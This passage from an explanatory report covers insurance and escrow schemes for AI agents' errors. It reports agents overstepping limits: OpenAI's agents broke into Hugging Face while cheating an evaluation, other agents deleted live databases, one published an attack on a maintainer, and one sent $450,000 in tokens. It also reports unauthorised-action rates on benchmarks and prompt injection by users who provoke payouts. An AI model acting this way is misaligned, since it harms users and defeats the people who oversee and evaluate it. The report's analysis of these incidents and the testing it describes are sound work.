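Suppose a customer asks the headphone shop's agent whether an old phone charger is safe to use. The agent wrongly says yes, and the battery, which turns out to be faulty, catches fire and burns the customer's carpet. The shop's general liability insurer would normally handle this claim. Under form CG 40 47, it could refuse to pay for the carpet or the shop's lawyers by arguing that the fire arose out of the agent's answer, though the shop would argue that it arose out of the faulty battery.

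PLUS (2026), a professional association for liability insurers, explains that an exclusion of claims "arising out of" injuries is broader than an exclusion of claims "for" injuries. It can also remove coverage for a shareholders' claim that directors mismanaged the company, if the mismanagement led to an injury. The broker Gallagher warns builders in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI was only one contributing factor.

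American courts often read "arising out of" as requiring only a loose causal link. However, an insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies, and courts tend to resolve ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. The shop therefore has a reasonable argument about the carpet, though it would have to pay legal fees to pursue it.

The definition of AI could cause as much trouble. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and can create "content or responses". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a factory camera system that passes an entire run of defective products. Most engineers wouldn't call this generative AI, but an insurer could argue that each "pass" is a response.

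Berkley's exclusion goes further because it applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that an opponent's weakly supported allegation could be enough to remove a company's cover. A provider that used no AI on a project might then have to disprove the allegation before its insurer would help.

No major court case has tested the new exclusions yet. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects the first disputes to be over professional and directors' policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, defended the exclusions by saying that underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure) might otherwise refuse a business altogether, which is a fair reason to have some exclusion available. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, wants narrower exclusions and said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion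 and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

### Policies written for AI

A few companies sell cover that names AI failures explicitly. They differ in what has to go wrong before they pay.

The reinsurer Munich Re has sold insurance for AI systems, called aiSure, since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular system, and Munich Re pays if the system falls below that standard. Munich Re has to measure the system before it can set the rate, so a customer with a better-tested system should get better terms. But an average rate is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. The invoice agent, for example, would have met a 99% target in the month of the $400,000 fraud.

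Armilla sells policies backed by the Lloyd's of London syndicates Chaucer and Axis Capital. They cover underperformance, made-up or inaccurate output and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer. Testudo launched its policy in January 2026 for fairly large businesses that use generative AI. The policy covers lawsuits, so it suits an employer sued by rejected job applicants but not a shop whose agent gives refunds it shouldn't, since the customers who receive them have no reason to sue.

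The insurer AXA XL added generative AI cover to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so using ChatGPT doesn't qualify a business. CSIS suggests that such cover is easier to sell when the customer controls the model, because the underwriter can check the training data and the tests. By this reasoning, customers who can't inspect the model are harder to insure, though they most need protection from its mistakes.

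### What AIUC tests before it offers cover

AIUC makes the most explicit link between testing and insurance. It said in its July 2025 launch announcement, carried by Insurance Journal, that audit results determine the price and availability of its cover. It offers limits of up to $50 million per customer.

The company's standard, AIUC-1, has six parts: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to the auditing firm Schellman, AIUC first helps the provider fix gaps in its policies and software, then tests the agent against attack scenarios based on real incidents. An audit follows, for which Schellman collects the evidence as an independent assessor. AIUC issues the certificate and repeats the technical tests every quarter.

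ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents to businesses, said its platform went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories (*ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*). The resulting insurance covers risks such as hallucinations, unauthorised actions and data leaks. If AIUC had divided the tests evenly, each category would have had about 417. An agent that passed every test in a category could still fail up to about 0.7% of similar tests.

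Quarterly testing is much better than a single test before signing, but an agent can change between tests. Zendesk can deploy a new model within 24 hours, so an agent like Zendesk's could run on a new model for almost three months before the next test. A careful insurer would require a new test after every model change.

The tests do cover some rule-breaking. Schellman's list includes unsafe tool calls, such as a payment the agent shouldn't make, along with hallucinations, leaked data, harmful output and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Most of these scenarios involve an outsider attacking the agent or the agent making a mistake. The published lists include no test for deception or for an agent that breaks a rule on its own to meet its target, so an agent could do well against attackers and still fail Li and colleagues' clinical-trial test.

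AIUC also has a conflict of interest. It wrote the standard, helps customers meet it, grades them and earns money from the insurance, so it has a commercial reason to let them pass. Selling insurance partly offsets this, because certifying customers carelessly can lead to claims, which gives AIUC more to lose than an ordinary auditor. The strength of this safeguard depends on how AIUC and other insurers split the cost of each claim.

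The size of the discount also matters. If a good audit takes 10% off a $100,000 premium, the provider saves $10,000. A certificate that wins the provider one large customer could easily be worth more.

### 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits

An insurer would like thousands of past claims to price an agent's mistakes. Swiss Re had more than 500,000 claims for human drivers when it studied Waymo. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organisation RAND had to rely on public databases of AI incidents and lawsuits for their September 2026 report *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*. Hinton (2026) summarises the results in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*.

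Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation or deepfakes. Of 249 lawsuits, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Businesses that buy AI services barely appear in either set, as Sellers (2026) also notes in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*.

This is weak evidence that those businesses are safe. A shop that loses $200 usually doesn't sue or make the news, unlike authors whose books were copied or a politician shown in a fake video. The shop may not notice the loss, or it may settle privately with its provider or absorb the cost. Contracts that forbid customers to publish performance data keep more errors out of public view.

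Insurers' records have a similar gap. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, but AI isn't among the top 20 causes in the claims data. Allianz says this is because insurers file many AI losses under cyber, directors' or product liability (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Employees also use AI without telling anyone, so its role in a loss can be impossible to trace.

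To show how hard AI insurance is to price, CSIS cites losses ranging from Air Canada's C$812 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison exaggerates the problem for a customer support agent, which isn't expected to download pirated works, as happened in the Anthropic case. An insurer could reasonably estimate losses from refund errors using a shop's own records. The range is a better argument against selling one policy for every kind of AI loss.

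Poor data can also make insurers reward the wrong precautions. Hinton reports that Kenneally examined 357 reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and found that no standard cybersecurity measure would have helped in 329 of them (92%). Strong passwords and software patches don't stop an agent with valid access from making a bad decision. If an insurer gives a discount for those measures, a provider may spend its budget on them and leave the agent's behaviour untested.

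### After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. According to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, Hugging Face called the break-in "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". The incident gave insurers a public example of agents doing something seriously harmful that nobody had ordered.

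Eleven days before OpenAI's acknowledgement, ISO confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. CSIS concludes that the market responded with exclusion. This may be true of general liability, but Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to agents. QBE said that conventional cyber incidents remain covered when AI causes them. Some insurers were discussing narrower exclusions for failures that hit many companies at once, and for costly decisions by an agent that is working as designed.

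A company in Hugging Face's position has a fairly ordinary cyber claim, since an intruder entered its systems without permission. Claims are harder in cases like that of PocketOS, whose agent deleted a live database using a valid access key, because there was no attacker. Coverage under many cyber policies depends on a security breach or on the actions of a "user". If the policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, an agent's actions might not count.

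The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *When AI goes off-script*, suggests that underwriters ask what stops an agent from reaching systems outside its task and whether the company has written down what its agents must never do. It expects companies with poor answers to face exclusions, restricted cover or higher premiums. These questions could lead to better access controls. But writing a ban takes much less work than testing whether the agent obeys it, so companies may not run those tests if insurers only review documents.

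The largest costs may come from outside the insurance market. California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of developing a dangerous product without adequate safeguards (Novak Jones, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*). Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for shared defences, but OpenAI hadn't agreed by the time CSIS wrote its paper.

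### Can insurers act as regulators?

Insurers have improved safety before. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and many American building and fire codes still come from it. Car insurers fund IIHS, whose crash tests have influenced vehicle design for decades. CSIS argues that insurers could improve AI safety faster than legislators could, because a business that needs cover has to accept the insurer's conditions. Trout (2026) makes a related case in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He has since joined AIUC, but he finished the research before joining and without its funding.

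Cyber insurance is a closer comparison than fire insurance, and its record is poor. In a 2025 study that CSIS discusses, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage instead of demanding good security. The insurers asked shallow questions, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks.

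Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham had already argued more broadly, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), that insurers often lack the ability or the incentive to make their customers safer. One reason is that if an insurer spends $5 million developing a good test for agents, its competitors may offer discounts to everyone who passes it without having paid for the research. Insurers also earn less from safer customers. If an insurer charges 20% more than a client's expected claims, reducing those claims from $500,000 to $250,000 cuts the insurer's margin from $100,000 to $50,000.

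The insurers' supporters accept much of this history but blame it on a lack of tools. Cyber insurers couldn't see inside their customers' systems, didn't pool their incident data and never agreed on standards they could audit. AI insurers could start with all three, and AIUC's repeated tests are an early attempt. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents and licensed organisations to check companies' safety claims. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require the collection of incident data, which suggests that insurers would need government help whichever side is right.

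This reply is plausible for agents, because an insurer can test them far more easily than a company's whole computer network. But insurers would still be under pressure to compete on price. If one insurer demands 5,000 tests and another sends a two-page questionnaire for the same premium, a provider with something to hide will choose the questionnaire. The cautious insurer must then demand fewer tests or lose customers, unless large buyers insist on the stricter certificate.

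### When one model causes every claim

Insurance works best when one customer's loss doesn't make other customers' losses more likely. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 providers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It should expect about ten losses a year. If the losses are independent, there will be more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years, so $20 million will nearly always cover a year's losses.

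If all 1,000 providers used the same language model, and the 1% were the chance that a faulty update harms every one of them, the average cost would still be $10 million a year. But the insurer would, on average, pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it would need access to $1 billion to pay the claims. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers can't afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

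Hinton lists other ways RAND thinks claims could pile up. Attackers might find one trick that works on many systems, or a court might rule that a common use of AI had been illegal all along. Better testing by one provider would do little to reduce the claims that follow from such a ruling.

Correlation also weakens the link between premiums and testing. The model developer is best placed to find a fault in the model, but the providers pay the premiums. An insurer that has paid the providers' claims can usually sue the developer only with the rights the providers had, and the developer's contracts cap its liability at twelve months of fees. The insurer could spread its risk by charging more to providers that use the most popular model, but this could push those providers towards a model that misbehaves more often.

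AI developers can't buy enough insurance to cover a catastrophe. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock market listing that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can pay, and that its insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion settlement. A developer pays for losses above its insurance limits from its own funds, which gives it a reason to prevent disasters as long as it could survive paying for them.

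AIUC and its co-authors are more optimistic. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which also found the silent cover, argues that insurers could offer coverage limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. CSIS proposes that the federal government cover losses above a set level from certified AI catastrophes, as it does for terrorism. This approach would need changes, because a nuclear accident or a bombing happens in one place, while a faulty AI model could harm thousands of businesses in different industries at once.

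A government guarantee would make insurers more willing to sell cover, but it has the same weakness as a liability cap. If taxpayers pay every loss above $10 billion, neither the developer nor its insurer saves anything by reducing a $50 billion disaster to a $20 billion one. To preserve the incentive to test, the government would have to base the price of the guarantee on the developer's tests, or require the tests directly.

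## Agent promises backed by money in escrow

An insurer has to work out how careful a provider is before it can set a fair premium. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that, despite its name, has no insurer and no premium. The provider promises that its agent will follow certain rules and deposits its own money in a reserve. If the agent breaks a rule, the user can claim a fixed sum from the reserve, so the provider would lose money even if the agent completed the task.

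### A misdirected email

The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, give the example of an agent that may email only approved recipients. The payout is 0.1 ETH (about $240) and the reserve is 1 ETH (about $2,400), at the exchange rate implied by the fees reported in the paper. ETH is the currency of Ethereum, a *blockchain*, or public ledger that no single company can rewrite.

1. The provider writes the promise as a program that checks every recipient against a list. It deposits the reserve in a *smart contract*, a program on the blockchain that holds and releases money.
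2. As the agent works, software records each action in the provider's database. By default, it publishes a *hash* after every ten records or 30 seconds. A hash is a short code computed from the records, and it no longer matches if someone alters them.
3. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a bond.
4. The provider has three days to send the signed records to an independent verifier, which compares them with the hashes and runs the program.
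5. If the agent broke the promise, the user gets the payout and the bond back. If it kept the promise, the provider gets the bond. The user also wins if the provider sends no records or the records don't match the hashes.

If the agent emails a contract to the wrong address, its user receives $240. Twenty wrong emails in the same session still bring only $240, because each session allows one payout per promise. The reserve can therefore pay for ten sessions. The escrow contract makes no partial payments, so an eleventh user gets nothing unless someone adds money.

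Recording costs less than a cent per session. All 14 test claims filed on a live network settled correctly, including one with altered records. But each payout was worth about two thousandths of a cent, so the tests provide little evidence of how people would behave with $240 at stake.

### Fixed payouts and measured losses

The $240 payout bears no relation to the harm. It's generous for a misdirected lunch invitation and almost worthless for a leaked merger plan.

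*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes paying for the measured loss instead. If an agent deletes too many database rows, the system first restores a backup, then pays for any remaining loss, up to an agreed limit. Before the agent takes another covered action, the provider's bond must cover all open claims plus the largest possible new one, which should leave enough money to pay later victims.

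However, their system, called Recourse, excludes leaked data and irreversible transfers because nobody can reliably undo them or measure the harm in advance. It would therefore cover neither the misdirected email nor the invoice agent's $400,000 payment to a fraudster. A fixed payout could apply to both, but $240 would make up very little of the manufacturer's loss.

In simulated database accidents, Recourse cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that only checked permissions and attempted repairs. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule did equally well. The blockchain is therefore useful mainly when the provider and its customers can't agree on a company to hold the money.

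### Completed tasks that break a rule

Promises backed by escrow add little to an outcome fee if agents rarely break rules while completing tasks. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often they do, using 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Eleven models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs. In 12.8% of those successful runs, the agent also changed or sent something without authorisation.

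The 12.8% figure is somewhat inflated. In 45 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask a question before acting. The benchmark sets no goal for these tasks, so every run counts as successful, even when the agent guesses. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs, or about one in 25, included an unauthorised action. This is the better estimate of how often a provider would earn an outcome fee despite such an action.

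An outcome fee would also hide large differences between models. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 took unauthorised actions in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the gap may have changed.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) suggests that most agent failures in business software don't involve forbidden actions. In 2,640 runs with at least one prohibition, agents obeyed every prohibition 91.2% of the time but met all the requirements only 66.8% of the time. About three-quarters of the failures involved no forbidden action. A reserve that backed only the prohibitions would not cover those failures, so the incentive to prevent them would have to come from the outcome fee.

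The count also depends on what qualifies as a violation, and few providers would promise $240 for a minor one. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline agent that correctly cancelled a customer's two duplicate bookings and earned a perfect score. The paper's checking tool still found violations, including a remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense", because the policy banned subjective comments.

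### How many violations the program finds

Hua and colleagues tested their system on three benchmarks. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in text that the agent reads, and each successful attack counts as a violation. τ³-bench is a newer version of the customer-service test τ-bench, and ClawsBench simulates office work.

The last two benchmarks don't fully check whether agents follow their policies, so the researchers relabelled 388 runs. Two people and three language models labelled 60 of them, and the models labelled the rest. On those 60, the models' combined verdict matched the majority of all five labellers 59 times, but high agreement was easier to reach because the models were three of the five.

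| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation | Detected | Detectable with better records | False alarms in clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GLM-4.7-Flash | 266 | 156 | 234 | 7 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 161 | 92 | 132 | 9 of 97 |
| τ³-bench, GLM-4.7-Flash | 111 | 15 | 78 | 0 of 53 |
| τ³-bench, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 154 | 31 | 131 | 0 of 10 |
| ClawsBench, GLM-5.2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 of 56 |
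| Total | 696 | 294 (42.2%) | 578 (83.0%) | 18 of 313 (5.8%) |

The paper's abstract gives different detection rates, 63.6% with existing records and 79.8% with better ones. The table is more reliable because its rows add up to its totals.

The two customer-service agents broke a policy in 68% and 94% of their runs, counting runs that failed the task. Both used small models, so a good commercial agent should do much better. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, broke a policy in four of its 60 office runs.

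The program missed violations mostly because the agents' records lacked information. For example, an agent may need a customer's consent before it cancels a flight, but the program can't find consent given in ordinary conversation. The 83.0% figure is a projection. It assumes that agents record such facts in a fixed format, and it relies on judgments by a language model and human reviewers about which violations better records would have exposed.

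Missing information also caused 15 of the 18 false alarms. In one run, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and supplied her address. The agent did so, but the address wasn't on the approved list, so the program found a violation. In real use, the provider would have owed the user $240.

### Rules that need judgement

The remaining 17% of violations involved content or intent that the program couldn't assess. A program can check whether a refund is within 30 days of purchase, but not whether a reply is misleading or a complaint deserves an exception.

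Hua and colleagues also considered nine real incidents. After a software project rejected one agent's contribution, the agent published an article attacking the maintainer. The records could show that the agent had published something, but the program couldn't decide whether it was defamatory. Another agent, asked for about $320 in cryptocurrency, sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate. A payment limit would easily have caught this transfer.

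The database that Replit's agent deleted, for which the company promised only a refund, is an intermediate case. A promise to get permission before destructive actions would have covered the deletion if Replit had listed the database tool as destructive and recorded its use. If an agent deletes files through a general command line, the program may detect the command but be unable to identify which files it will delete.

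A narrow rule can also fail to cover some harms. *Task Success Is Not Enough* includes a request to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email to a colleague when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. If the agent picks the wrong email but the colleague is an approved recipient, it still keeps its promise to email only approved recipients.

### Records in the provider's hands

The hashes make it hard for the provider to change a record after publishing its hash, but they can't show that the record was true or complete to begin with. In the tests, it took about 12 seconds on average for a hash to cover a record, and a dishonest provider could alter the record during that time. It could also leave an action out. The scheme therefore depends on the provider recording honestly, even though an honest record may cost it money.

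Bindschaedler and colleagues trust these records less. Recourse pays automatically only if an outside party, such as the company hosting the database, signs the record, or if anyone can check it against public data. If only the agent's operator vouches for a record, it goes to arbitration. This is safer, but it requires the outside company's cooperation and may take longer.

The three-day deadline removes the advantage of ignoring a claim, which is an improvement over leaving the evidence on the provider's servers. But a provider that sends nothing pays the same $240 as one whose records prove a violation. If the records would also support a $400,000 lawsuit, the provider has a strong financial reason to pay the $240 and withhold them from the verifier, though a court might still order their disclosure.

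### Users who provoke violations

A user can also try to make the agent break its promise. They might email themselves hidden instructions to forward a file to an unapproved address, ask the agent to read the email, and claim the payout if it forwards the file. The bond doesn't deter this, because the user gets it back if the violation is real.

On AgentDojo, attacks on GLM-4.7-Flash succeeded in 266 of 949 combinations of task and attack, and the program detected 156 of those violations. A user whose attacks succeeded and were detected at the same rate would earn $240 about once every six sessions and empty the reserve in about 60 sessions. Limiting payouts to one per session slows this but doesn't stop it. The false alarm over the hotel email suggests an even easier method, since that user didn't have to trick the agent.

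These users would give the provider some useful information. Software companies already pay outsiders to report security flaws, and $240 is a modest price for learning that an agent obeys hidden instructions. But the money comes from the reserve meant to compensate real victims. A provider could reduce the problem by excluding violations that users cause deliberately, though the program can't determine what a user intended.

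### Does the reserve pay for testing?

In the earlier example, an agent handles a million tasks a year and makes 1,000 errors, and a $200,000 testing programme would halve the number of errors. The table below assumes that every error breaks a promise, happens in a separate session and leads to a claim, and that the provider never refills the reserve.

| Payout | Reserve | Paid out without testing | Paid out with testing | Saving |
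|---|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |
| $240 | $240,000 | $240,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| $500 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

With the sums in the email example, testing saves the provider nothing, because 500 errors would empty the reserve just as 1,000 would. The reserve works like a liability cap that all the users share. Even if only one victim in 50 claimed, the provider would lose the whole $2,400 with or without testing. The programme is justified only in the last row, and only if at least four victims in five claim.

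A provider might refill the reserve to keep its customers, since anyone can see on the blockchain how much is left and an empty reserve would look bad. If it always refilled the reserve, its position would match the second row, which still doesn't justify $200,000 of testing. The sums are only an illustration, and Hua and colleagues leave how to set payouts and reserves to later work.

Even large sums might not lead to much testing, because for many rules the provider can block violations more cheaply. It already has a program that can recognise a violation, so it can run a similar check before the agent acts. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that such checks can also help agents complete their tasks, since a forbidden change can leave a database in the wrong state. The checks work only for rules that a program can apply using the system's data, but those are largely the rules that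 a reserve can back.

The provider also chooses its own promises. It could sensibly promise that no refund will go out after 30 days, block late refunds automatically, and promise nothing about whether the agent misleads customers. The shop would lose less to late refunds, but the provider would have little new reason to find out how the agent behaves in ways that software can't block.

### Payment after an AI judge approves

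An AI judge could enforce some rules that a program can't. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose contracts that state both the task and its constraints, such as data the agent must not access. An AI judge would pass or fail the work, and the provider would be paid only for a pass.

This means the user doesn't have to notice a violation. If the judge checked every refund, the chance that someone finds the harm (*d* in the testing inequality) could be close to 1. But the provider would lose only its fee for each wrong refund caught. At $1 a case, it would lose $900 if the judge caught 900 of 1,000 wrong refunds, far less than the testing programme costs. The shop might gain more from the list of 900 wrong refunds than from the withheld fees.

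A larger penalty would help. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents also put up a stake before taking on high-consequence tasks, and forfeit it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes holding the fee in escrow and adding a penalty that rises with the severity of the violation, but leaves the details to future work.

The judge's mistakes matter more as the penalty grows. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to find policy violations in completed tasks, and human reviewers confirmed about 94% to 95% of its findings on airline tasks. That is encouraging, but GPT-5 had information about the correct solution, which a judge of live work wouldn't have. The reviewers also examined only the runs it flagged, so the figure doesn't measure how many violations it missed.

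When violations are rare, even a good judge's failing verdicts are unreliable. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of the 999,000 correct tasks, it would withhold 9,990 fees that the provider had earned, along with the 900 it was right to withhold. The provider could then save more by learning what leads the judge to fail correct work than by preventing wrong refunds.

Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the judges, test them strictly and protect them from manipulation. Zendesk's verifier wouldn't meet the independence condition because the company runs it. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that safety checks can make careful agents slower and more expensive, so careless ones may win the customers. They propose a safety certificate that buyers will pay extra for, but this depends on buyers knowing what the certificate is worth.
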